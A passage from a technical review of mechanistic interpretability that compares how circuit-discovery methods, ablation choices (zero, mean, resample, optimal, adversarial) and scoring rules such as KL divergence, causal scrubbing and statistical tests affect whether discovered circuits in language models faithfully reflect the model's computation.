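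The last column is evidence against this. In Pythia-1.4b, adding the edges specific to one condition raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The condition-specific edges therefore help with copying in general. They are also mostly unstable, since about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three searches for their condition. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked.

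Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models circuits for common words transferred better to rarer words than the reverse. Edges specific to one frequency band again helped nearly as much on the other bands as on their own.

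The researchers also intervened on the full models. They took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band, inserted it into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models this happened at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was often close to the output (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, for example). By then the model may already have copied the answer to the last position. The swaps show that the answer has the same format in every band, but they are weaker evidence of how the model computed it.

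The positive control, the cue-word task with a copying rule and a memorised rule, shows that the method can detect different mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9% on average, compared with 21.1% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The two rules are unusually well separated in these models, so the method could still miss a subtler difference.

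### Scoring nodes or edges

Differences like these can disappear if a study scores circuits by their nodes. Suppose a head sends signals to 50 later nodes and the search keeps only one of those edges. An edge-level test ablates the other 49, but a node-level test keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit. The node-level result therefore depends partly on connections that the search rejected.

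In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping only the strict core's own edges in Pythia-1.4b gave an accuracy of about 12%, while keeping all outgoing edges of the core's nodes gave about 97%. A researcher who used the second, node-level score would conclude that the core is nearly sufficient and see no need for the edges it lacks. In the smaller Pythia-70m, the two accuracies differed by 22 percentage points.

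Comparing nodes can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. The two IOI circuits with an edge overlap of 4.1% have a node overlap of 64.2%. But each contains about 70% of all nodes, so two random selections of the same size would have an overlap of about 54%. A node-level claim, such as "these heads move the name", can still be useful, but it doesn't show which connections the model uses.

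### Why the circuits differ

There are at least three possible reasons why searches find different circuits for one task, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model has several redundant mechanisms | The model still works when one circuit is removed, because another takes over |
| Each circuit is a partial description of one mechanism | The circuits share a core, and their other edges are largely interchangeable |
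| The test accepts false circuits | Some circuits that pass work differently from the model or fail under another ablation |

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* seems to favour redundancy as the interpretation, arguing that the different circuits are already active when the model runs normally. The removal tests don't fit fully independent mechanisms. Removing the first IOI circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. If the second circuit were a complete alternative, the model should do much better. Both circuits could depend on the 96 edges they share, but then they aren't independent. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the model, so it may have selected for this drop in accuracy.

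The copying experiments avoid that complication, because ACDC doesn't select circuits based on whether the model fails without them. Accuracy fell to zero when 69 of the 75 circuits were removed, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. This doesn't rule out redundancy in parts of the mechanism, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes redundancy within the model as consistent with its results but unproven, and says that settling the question would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

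The data fit better with the circuits being partial descriptions of one mechanism. The circuits share a core that accounts for most of their performance when it includes edges found in most conditions, and the remaining edges improve performance on every kind of word. ACDC decides whether to keep each edge one at a time, and each decision affects the next. If several connections can perform much the same function, a small difference in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps.

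The three-edge circuit looks more like a false circuit if it works by counting names. Yavuz gives another example of how zero ablation can mislead. Twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they couldn't have determined which city the model chose. Setting them to zero reduced the lead because the model needed their usual, nearly constant output.

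The two IOI circuits that share almost no edges could be partial descriptions, false circuits or a mixture. Their accuracy under zero ablation doesn't distinguish these cases. Comparing the kept nodes' activations with those in the intact model would help, as would testing both circuits under resample ablation.

The task may also really be several tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits separately on variants of a task, such as IOI sentences with three people or with different syntax. Across 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and three models, circuits for one variant often failed on the other. If only one of the two circuits fails on the other's variant, it may just be missing some edges. The paper treats failure in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, and found such pairs for IOI in all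 three models. This variation between task variants is a separate problem from getting different circuits in different runs on the same prompts.

### Why agreement is not enough

A search can make the same mistake on every run, so agreement between runs does not show that the circuits are correct. In Drori's repeated gender experiment, many of the circuits followed the same wrong rule because all the runs used prompts that allowed it. More runs on those prompts would only have produced more such circuits.

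Repeated runs of an algorithm can also agree because of an arbitrary choice built into it. ACDC finds largely the same circuit each time because it examines the heads in a fixed order, but heads in the same layer have no natural order. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied the order within each layer, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common.

Even an 80% overlap between circuits found on different prompts can be uninformative if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap just as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found substantial overlap between unrelated tasks in five language models when circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. These circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but they contained mostly the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied a lot between examples.

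## Whether better output scores or other ablations solve the problem

Drori's circuits came from a search that scored them on how well they predicted the right answers and set everything outside them to zero. A researcher can keep the search but score circuits against the model's own outputs, and choose replacement values that help the circuits less.

### What KL divergence fixes

The gradients show how KL divergence differs from task loss. If $z_y$ is the circuit's logit for token $y$, then on a single prompt

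$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_y}=p_C(y)-\mathbf{1}[y=y^*],\qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_y}=p_C(y)-p_M(y).$$

Training on task loss keeps raising the right answer's probability until it reaches 1. Training on KL divergence stops when the circuit's probabilities equal the model's, and it lowers the right answer's probability if the circuit is more confident in that answer than the model is.

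In the earlier example with five components (+3, +2, −4, +1.5 and −0.5), the full model has a logit difference of 2, and a search that minimizes task loss would select the +3 component alone over the full set. The KL divergence from the full model is 0.041 for that component, 0.41 for the three positive components together and 0 for the +2 component. A search that minimizes KL divergence would therefore keep only the +2 component, which matches the full model's confidence but omits the other four components.

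The overshoot can be large. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared the IOI circuits that several searches found in GPT-2 small.

| Search method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 95.2% | 3.62 | 0.17 |
| Haider and colleagues | 95.8% | 5.01 | 0.47 |
| Yu and colleagues | 93.1% | 8.75 | 6.69 |

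GPT-2 small's own logit difference was 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences, which use different templates. A search on KL divergence found the circuit closest to that figure. Haider and colleagues combine KL divergence with a term that rewards a wide margin between the two names, and Yu and colleagues train for task performance. The methods also differ in their ablations. Yu and colleagues use zero ablation, while the other two methods use activations from an altered prompt. The three circuits look about equally good if they are compared only on accuracy.

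KL divergence would also rule out Drori's nonsense circuit, because the original model presumably doesn't give those answers. But it can't guarantee that a circuit that matches the model's outputs uses the same parts of the model. Two of the searches Conmy and colleagues tested had some success reproducing a trained network's outputs from a scrambled one. Circuits from KL searches also missed most of GPT-2 small's errors on IOI.

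### How published scores moved with the ablation

In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored published circuits using different ablations. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They had described the circuit as connections between heads at particular word positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the median score rose to well over 100%, although this method best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, also lowered scores.

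Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues had used the first calculation, and the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

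The docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in Python documentation, was just as sensitive. With connections ablated, it scored much better under mean than under resample ablation. Its score also changed a lot when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the word positions its discoverers had specified. The low scores suggest that it also performs significant computation at other positions. Geng and colleagues later found that, under resample ablation of its connections, the circuit matched the model's answer on only 34% of prompts.

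A third circuit, for naming the sport an athlete plays, shows why mean and resample ablation can differ so much. With three possible sports, mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the replacement prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport and so supplied evidence for a wrong answer.

Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that scores each circuit in several ways. An IOI circuit for Gemma-2 2B had a normalised score of 1.00 when activations from another prompt replaced the excluded connections, and 0.24 when zeros replaced the excluded nodes. The contrast was even sharper for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model.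 When activations from a harmless request replaced those outside the circuit, it recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When zeros replaced them, it leaned towards complying with the harmful requests. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the circuit produces the refusal or that it works against it, depending on the test.

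### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not have a single best circuit, because the ablation partly defines what the circuit has to do. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because a compiler built its weights from a short program. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

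Conmy and colleagues tested three searches that relied on resample ablation, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. The searches seemed to miss part of the mechanism. Miller and colleagues instead used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and made all three searches ablate connections. Every search then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a list.

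This explains well why zero, mean and resample ablation give different results. A circuit that only has to choose which name to output has a smaller task than one that must also work out that a name comes next. But the order of averaging changes the score without changing the circuit's task, so some of the variation comes only from how the score is measured. The intact model performs the same computation whichever ablation the researcher uses. If changing the ablation changes the best circuit, a good score under one ablation can't by itself identify that computation.

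### Zero, mean or a fitted constant

Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. In the conclusion of *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, he doubts that choice and suggests mean ablation might have given more faithful, though much larger, circuits. In a commenter's experiments, however, mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits than zero ablation.

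Both results are plausible, because zero ablation has two opposing effects on circuit size. It removes signals that are always present, so the circuit may need extra nodes to supply them. It also shrinks the residual stream more, so layer normalisation amplifies the remaining nodes more and the circuit can be smaller. Either effect could be larger in a given model. Pruning with both ablations while holding the normalisation scales fixed would help separate the two effects.

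The choice of ablation can also change which component appears responsible for an effect. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an attention head that seemed to drive a feature of a model's activations under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation. The post attributes the difference to later parts of the network reacting unpredictably to an output of exactly zero, which the head never produces during training. A second feature fell by about 30% under both ablations, which is much better evidence that the head affects it.

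*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each component with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. This is a clear advantage when measuring a component's importance, because if even the best constant raises the loss, the increase can't be due to an unlucky choice of constant. The method also produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablations did. But that result is ambiguous evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because fitting the constants can improve a circuit's score without making the circuit more like the model.

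A constant that replaces an ablated node carries no information about the prompt, but it can change what the kept nodes compute from their other inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\,g+b)$, where $g$ is +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and $b$ comes from nodes outside the circuit. On the task's prompts $b$ is −3, so the neuron outputs 0 for both genders and doesn't affect the model's answer.

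| Replacement for $b$ | Output for a female name | Output for a male name |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Average over general text, here −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value on another task prompt, −3 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation over general text both turn an inactive neuron into a gender detector, which a circuit search could use. Mean ablation over the task's own prompts would avoid the problem in this case, because $b$ is the same on all of them.

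### Activations from another prompt

Haider and colleagues argue for resample ablation because zero and mean ablation push the network into unfamiliar states. In those states, they say, the search may find a new solution, much as searching over masks can find working classifiers in random networks. Their method takes the replacement values from a prompt with a different answer. For a sentence about a war that started in 1950, for example, it uses one about a war that started in 1901. They call this "actively adversarial" because the nodes outside the circuit carry evidence against the right answer.

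That description doesn't fit nodes that oppose the right answer in the first place. Suppose every component's contribution changes sign on the replacement prompt. If the kept components add up to $c$ and all of them together add up to $m$, the circuit's logit difference is

$$c-(m-c)=2c-m.$$

In the five-component example, $m$ is 2. The +3 component alone has a logit difference of 4, compared with 3 under zero ablation, because resampling turns the omitted components' net push against the right answer into a push for it. Its task loss falls from 0.049 to 0.018, so it looks even better. Its KL divergence rises from 0.041 to 0.13, which makes the problem easier to notice for a researcher who scores circuits on KL divergence. But the +2 component alone still has a logit difference of exactly 2, so neither resample ablation nor KL divergence exposes omitted components that cancel.

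Resample ablation also produces some unnatural states. Each replacement value occurs on a real prompt, but a kept node may receive some inputs from one prompt and the rest from another, a combination that no single prompt would produce.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

In their comparison of equally large circuits, published in October 2026, Geng and colleagues measured $F$, each circuit's negative KL divergence from the model on 100 validation prompts, and $Q$, how often it gave the model's answer (or, for war dates, a valid year) on 100 other prompts. They always measured $Q$ under resample ablation, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt. A pair of circuits $B$ and $W$ is misranked if

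$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B).$$

They ran each of four discovery methods 30 times on each task (IOI, war dates, Python documentation and completing acronyms). The table shows how many pairs of circuits from the same method were misranked under each ablation used to compute $F$.

| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
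| Hanna and colleagues | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Without ties, a score unrelated to $Q$ would misrank about half of the pairs, so some of these rates are not much better than chance. Using another score hardly helped. Under resample ablation, the misranking rate across all four methods was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a score based on probabilities.

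Geng and colleagues also built circuits without a search, to rule out the search methods as the cause. They replaced components of the published circuits, from a single one up to 75% of them, with others from the same model. On war dates, resample ablation misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits and zero ablation misranked 53.4%. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the better score gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often on average. On IOI, however, zero ablation misranked fewer pairs (19.5%) than mean ablation did (24.7%).

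The misrankings under resample ablation are much less serious than their frequency suggests. Among the discovered circuits, the average loss in $Q$ was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the method. Where each prompt has one answer, $Q$ is computed from 300 answers, so one point is three answers. Sampling noise could therefore explain some of the misrankings. The losses under zero ablation are more serious. Among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, the median loss was 14.1 points under zero ablation and 1.0 under resample ablation.

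### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the replaced signals had caused the misrankings. They chose 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both the validation and the test prompts and whose $Q$ differed by at least half a point. Half of the pairs came from small benchmark models with known mechanisms. Geng and colleagues left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the excluded connections to the values they have when the intact model processes the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, each restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of excluded connections. They counted a pair as repaired only if the same selection ranked the two circuits correctly on both sets of prompts.

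They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resample ablation had misranked. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single node. These small repairs are the most informative because they leave most of the original ablation in place.

The figure of 96 is less decisive than it looks, because two circuits can be ranked in only two ways, and the search had up to 50 chances to reverse each ranking. Requiring the repair to work on new prompts makes a fluke less likely, but almost any large disturbance might reverse a close ranking on both sets of prompts. The natural comparison is how often the same procedure reverses pairs that were already in the right order. Geng and colleagues warn that restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself, so they use restoration to diagnose the problem and don't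 propose it as a better score.

### What the misranking rates measure

The measure that decides which circuit is better, $Q$, also comes from a pruned model. This affects how to read the misranking rates.

Under resample ablation, $F$ and $Q$ measure the same kind of run in different ways, so they can favor different circuits without either being wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.52. A circuit that gives it 0.48 has a KL divergence of only 0.003, but its top answer differs from the model's. A circuit that gives it 0.90 has a KL divergence of 0.47 and the same top answer as the model. The second circuit has the better $Q$ on this prompt, but the first is arguably a much closer copy of the model.

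The rates for zero and mean ablation also include disagreement between those ablations and resampling. A circuit that works well with zeros and badly with activations from other prompts counts as misranked because Geng and colleagues chose resampling for $Q$. If zero ablation were the standard, resample ablation might misrank circuits instead. The high rates for zero ablation therefore support Miller and colleagues' view that the ablation partly defines the task, but don't prove that resampling is closer to the truth.

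The benchmark models are better evidence because their mechanisms are known. In one of them, the real mechanism gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time. Geng and colleagues compared it with edited versions of itself, and scoring with zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs. In those pairs, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. Gaps that large can only come from ranking a damaged circuit above the real mechanism, which is a clear failure of the score.

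In the same models, picking the circuit with the highest $Q$ would often have meant passing over the real mechanism. On nine of the ten benchmark tasks, circuits from Hanna and colleagues' method had a higher average $Q$ than the real mechanism of the same size, though by at most 2.5 points. On the tenth, both scored 100%.

### Checking with something the search did not optimise

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, recommend evaluating a circuit with a different measure from the one used to select it. For image classifiers, they choose connections by logit difference and then report classification accuracy. This guards against a circuit that scores well only because of a quirk in one formula. But logit difference and accuracy are closely related, and both are calculated from the same pruned model, so any distortion from the ablation remains. Among the circuits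 Geng and colleagues discovered for the four language-model tasks, the circuit with the lower $Q$ did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. A more independent check would also change the ablation or examine the intact model.

Another possible check is whether a circuit is useful in practice. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the parts of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, removed the 30% that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much of its accuracy on yes/no questions the model kept. Methods whose circuits scored better under activation patching tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Hanna and colleagues' method preserved 57% of the original accuracy, barely more than the 52% for random removal, while a learned mask preserved 99%. Seth and colleagues stress that these results come from a single combination of model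 and task, and that the correlation changes sign on other tasks.

Part of the mismatch may again come from the ablation. Removing a component sets its output to zero, whereas activation patching preserves everything that the two prompts have in common. The results for quantisation, which compresses a model by storing some components less precisely, fit this explanation. The score under zero ablation predicted how much accuracy a model kept (a correlation of 0.73), while the patching score didn't (0.23, not statistically significant). Seth and colleagues advise anyone who plans to modify a model to measure the effect of the change directly. That is sound advice for engineering, but correct answers from a pruned model are only further evidence that the remaining components are sufficient.

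### Which of Drori's failures these changes would cure

Of the failures that Drori found, the nonsense task is the only one that KL divergence would clearly prevent.

Resample ablation would probably restore the missing attention pattern in the pronoun circuit, but the circuit would still leave out how the head finds the name. If the replacement prompt has a name in the same position, the head's queries and keys from that prompt will still direct it to the name, so the pruned head would behave like the original. A researcher who wants the circuit to include that step needs an ablation that removes it, such as the average over general text that Gao and colleagues use.

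Fewer nodes should change roles, since signals that are active on every name would stay in place. The neuron example shows how a node's role can change, but not how often this would happen in a real model, so researchers would still have to compare activations before and after pruning.

The circuits that used the second name's gender could still score well under both changes. When the two names in a prompt have opposite genders, those circuits can match both the model's answers and its probabilities. Replacement prompts with opposite-gender names don't help, because the second name's gender still determines the right pronoun in all of them.

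## Interventions designed to break a circuit claim

Most of the tests described so far replace everything outside a circuit in one fixed way, and a search can find a circuit that happens to do well under that replacement. A harder test treats the circuit as a claim about which changes to the model do not affect the behaviour. If the claim is true, a wide range of interventions should leave the behaviour intact, so a researcher can test it by looking for one that disrupts the behaviour.

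### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Causal scrubbing is the best-known test of this kind, and Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass it. In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues ask for a hypothesis in three parts: the model's graph, a simpler graph of what the researcher thinks the model computes, and a mapping from each node of the simpler graph to a node of the model. Under the hypothesis, a node that represents only some feature of the prompt can take its activation from any other prompt with the same value of that feature, and an irrelevant node can take its activation from any prompt. The algorithm works back from the output and makes every permitted swap at once, choosing the replacement prompts at random.

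Take Drori's pronoun task, and the hypothesis that head 7 passes on the gender of the name while nothing else affects the choice between "he" and "she". For the prompt "when mia was at the park," one round of scrubbing goes like this:

1. The hypothesis treats everything that bypasses head 7 as irrelevant, so those activations come from a random prompt, say "when leo ran to the beach,".
2. Head 7's output should depend only on gender, so it comes from another prompt with a female name, say "when rita went to the woods,".
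3. The researcher runs the rest of the model on this mixture and records the loss on "she".

After many rounds, the researcher compares the average loss with the original model's. Chan and colleagues express the result as

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the model's loss after shuffling the correct answers among the prompts.

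Suppose that "he" and "she" are the only possible answers, that head 7 adds 2 to the right pronoun's logit difference, and that other gender-detecting parts of the model add 1. The model's logit difference is 3 and its loss is 0.049. Zero-ablating everything except head 7 leaves a difference of 2 and a loss of 0.127, which would pass a target of 0.15. Under scrubbing, the other parts carry the wrong gender half the time, so the difference is 3 on half the rounds and 1 on the rest. The average loss rises to 0.181, and the hypothesis recovers 91%. The missing 9% reflects the gender signal that the hypothesis omits.

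A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and is harder to satisfy. The researcher might add that head 7 gets the gender from two value nodes at the name, and that its attention pattern doesn't matter. The values would then come from a third prompt with a female name and the attention pattern from a fourth prompt. Scrubbing would probably miss that the claim about the attention pattern is wrong, because Drori's prompts all put the name in second place and a pattern taken from any of them still attends to the name. Chan and colleagues note that the method can only build tests from the data it has.

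### What slips through, and whether the test is too strict

Swaps also require an exact match on the feature, which makes continuous features awkward to test. For example, a node might represent how strongly a name is associated with one gender. A researcher testing this would want to swap names with nearly equal values, but the algorithm only allows swaps between names with identical values. In a list of ten names, each name may be interchangeable only with itself, so the test would check very little.

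A false hypothesis can even give the scrubbed model a lower loss than the original model. Suppose the right answer has a logit advantage of 2, and two noisy components either both add 1 or both subtract 1. The logit difference is then 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the average loss is 0.356. If the hypothesis ignores the link between the components, causal scrubbing samples them separately. They then cancel half the time, and the average loss falls to 0.241. Chan and colleagues list this among the method's known failures, along with hypotheses that omit inhibitory components.

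The more common complaint is that causal scrubbing asks too much. Drori calls it "possibly too strict" in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and one reader of the original post worried that it sets too high a bar for a legitimate circuit. The worry is understandable given the published scores. Chan and colleagues tested an account of how a small transformer classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial versions of the account recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version, which mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, recovered 72%. For induction in a two-layer language model, the textbook account recovered only 35%. Adding several pathways, such as one that lets the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

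It isn't obvious what a score like 72% means. Chan and colleagues admit an inconsistency, since they allow only swaps that should do no harm at all, yet accept hypotheses that lose some performance. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the numbers. In a later review he called the metric by far the most reasonable one available, but said that it had mainly produced negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability research. He thought others had been slow to adopt it because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. It can also take a long time to compute, because in the worst case the number of paths to recompute grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

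A low score could mean that the test is unreasonable or that the explanation is poor. There is some evidence for the second. Another researcher replied to Shlegeris that hypotheses about toy models, including one trained on modular arithmetic, had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. So an explanation can pass the test, at least when the mechanism is simple and well understood.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

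Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis about what the nodes represent, but most automated searches produce only a subgraph. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, researchers often call such a subgraph faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into statistical tests, three of them deliberately strict.

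The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, a good circuit should satisfy

$$\Big|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\Big|<\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon=0.1$ in their experiments. In other words, the circuit and the model should beat each other about equally often.

In the independence test, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the intact model's scores from prompt to prompt. If they do, some information about the task lies outside the circuit.

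The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times to estimate how much removing an irrelevant edge affects the score. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing these random edges.

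Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers with known circuits, and these passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and war-dates circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the war-dates circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

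Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's and ignores the size of the gap. A circuit that is 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that is off by 3 in a random direction is higher half the time and passes. The equivalence and independence tests also use a good circuit as the null hypothesis, so they are easier to pass with a small set of prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

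Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI and war-dates circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained transformers also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside it. But when activations from altered prompts replaced the missing ones, removing the whole model did less damage on IOI and war dates than removing only the circuit. This did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage on removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

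### Proof over a whole range of replacements

Each of these tests still samples its replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They call a circuit robust to patching if its logits stay within a set tolerance of the model's, no matter which input in the range supplies the activations outside the circuit.

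The experiments used small image classifiers. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the dataset and the ablation. When the search itself used the verifier, every circuit was robust by construction. These circuits were also about as small as the others (17 neurons against 19 or 20 for handwritten digits). However, for one set of photographs, the search took about an hour and a half with the verifier, compared with a fraction of a second with ordinary ablation, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

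The paper also clarifies what "minimal" can mean. Its example is a network that outputs the XOR of six nodes. One node computes $x_2$, two compute $x_1$, two compute $x_1\oplus x_2$ and one is always zero, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit with only the $x_2$ node and both $x_1$ nodes also outputs $x_2$. Removing any one of these three nodes gives a wrong answer, so a search that tests nodes one at a time would not shrink the circuit further. But removing both $x_1$ nodes together leaves the output unchanged, because they cancel.

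If adding nodes to a working circuit can break it, a search that removes nodes one at a time can get stuck at a circuit from which a group of nodes could still be removed. Ordinary scores allow this. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, and Anani and colleagues found that the accuracy of their image circuits peaked at a middling size and then fell as more nodes were added. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under their criterion, adding nodes cannot break a working circuit if the range of replacements includes the inputs being explained and any mixture of permitted activations is also permitted. Restoring a node to its normal value is then one of the replacements under which the circuit already works. A one-at-a-time search will therefore end at a circuit from which no group of nodes can be removed.

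### Ablating the worst combination

Language models are too large for such proofs, but researchers can search for the worst case directly. Wang and colleagues ran a similar search inside the IOI circuit, greedily looking for the subset whose removal exposed the largest gap. Adversarial ablation instead searches over the components outside the circuit. If those components really don't matter, ablating any combination of them, wholly or in part, should not change the answer.

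Ordinary ablation tests a circuit only with everything outside it switched off. In the earlier example with contributions of +3, +2, −4, +1.5 and −0.5, the +2 component alone passes this test perfectly. An adversary would instead ablate only +3 and +1.5, leaving −4 and −0.5 active. The logit difference then falls from 2 to −2.5, and the loss rises from 0.127 to 2.58.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turn this into an optimisation. Each component $i$ has an importance $g_i$ between 0 and 1, which the search learns, and the adversary controls a second number $r_i$ in the same range. The component's mask is

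$$m_i=g_i+(1-g_i)\,r_i .$$

If $g_i=1$, the component is in the circuit and stays on whatever the adversary does. If $g_i=0$, the mask equals $r_i$ and the adversary has full control. In simplified form, the search solves

$$\min_g\Big[\max_r L(g,r)+\lambda\sum_i g_i^{\,p}\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss with those masks, $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a component and $p$ is a constant (0.3 for the circuits below). The two sides take turns. With the importances fixed, the adversary raises the loss by gradient ascent on $r$, clipping each value to between 0 and 1. Then the search adjusts $g$ to lower the loss against that attack. A milder version, stochastic ablation, draws each $r_i$ at random. Bushnaq and colleagues train on an equal mixture of the two.

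A circuit can therefore no longer outperform the model. The adversary can choose to ablate nothing, so the circuit's worst loss is at least the full model's loss. This alone solves the problem raised by Drori's nonsense task, as KL divergence does. A commenter on Drori's post who recommended the method added that it removes the need to freeze layer normalisation. In the earlier example, one node out of ten reached a loss of 0.007 because ablation had shrunk the residual stream. An adversary can leave most of the stream in place and ablate only the other nine helpful nodes, which brings the loss back to about 0.60.

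Bushnaq and colleagues are also this strict because they want to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. If circuit $S_1$ explains one prompt and $S_2$ another, the union of the two should still work on both. Ordinary ablation does not ensure this, because $S_2$ may contain a component that disrupts $S_1$. Under the adversarial criterion, $S_1$ must already work whether the components that $S_2$ adds are on or off.

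### The princess and the bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into components smaller than heads or neurons, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. The model used about 10,000 of these components. A node in one of their graphs is one component at one position in the prompt.

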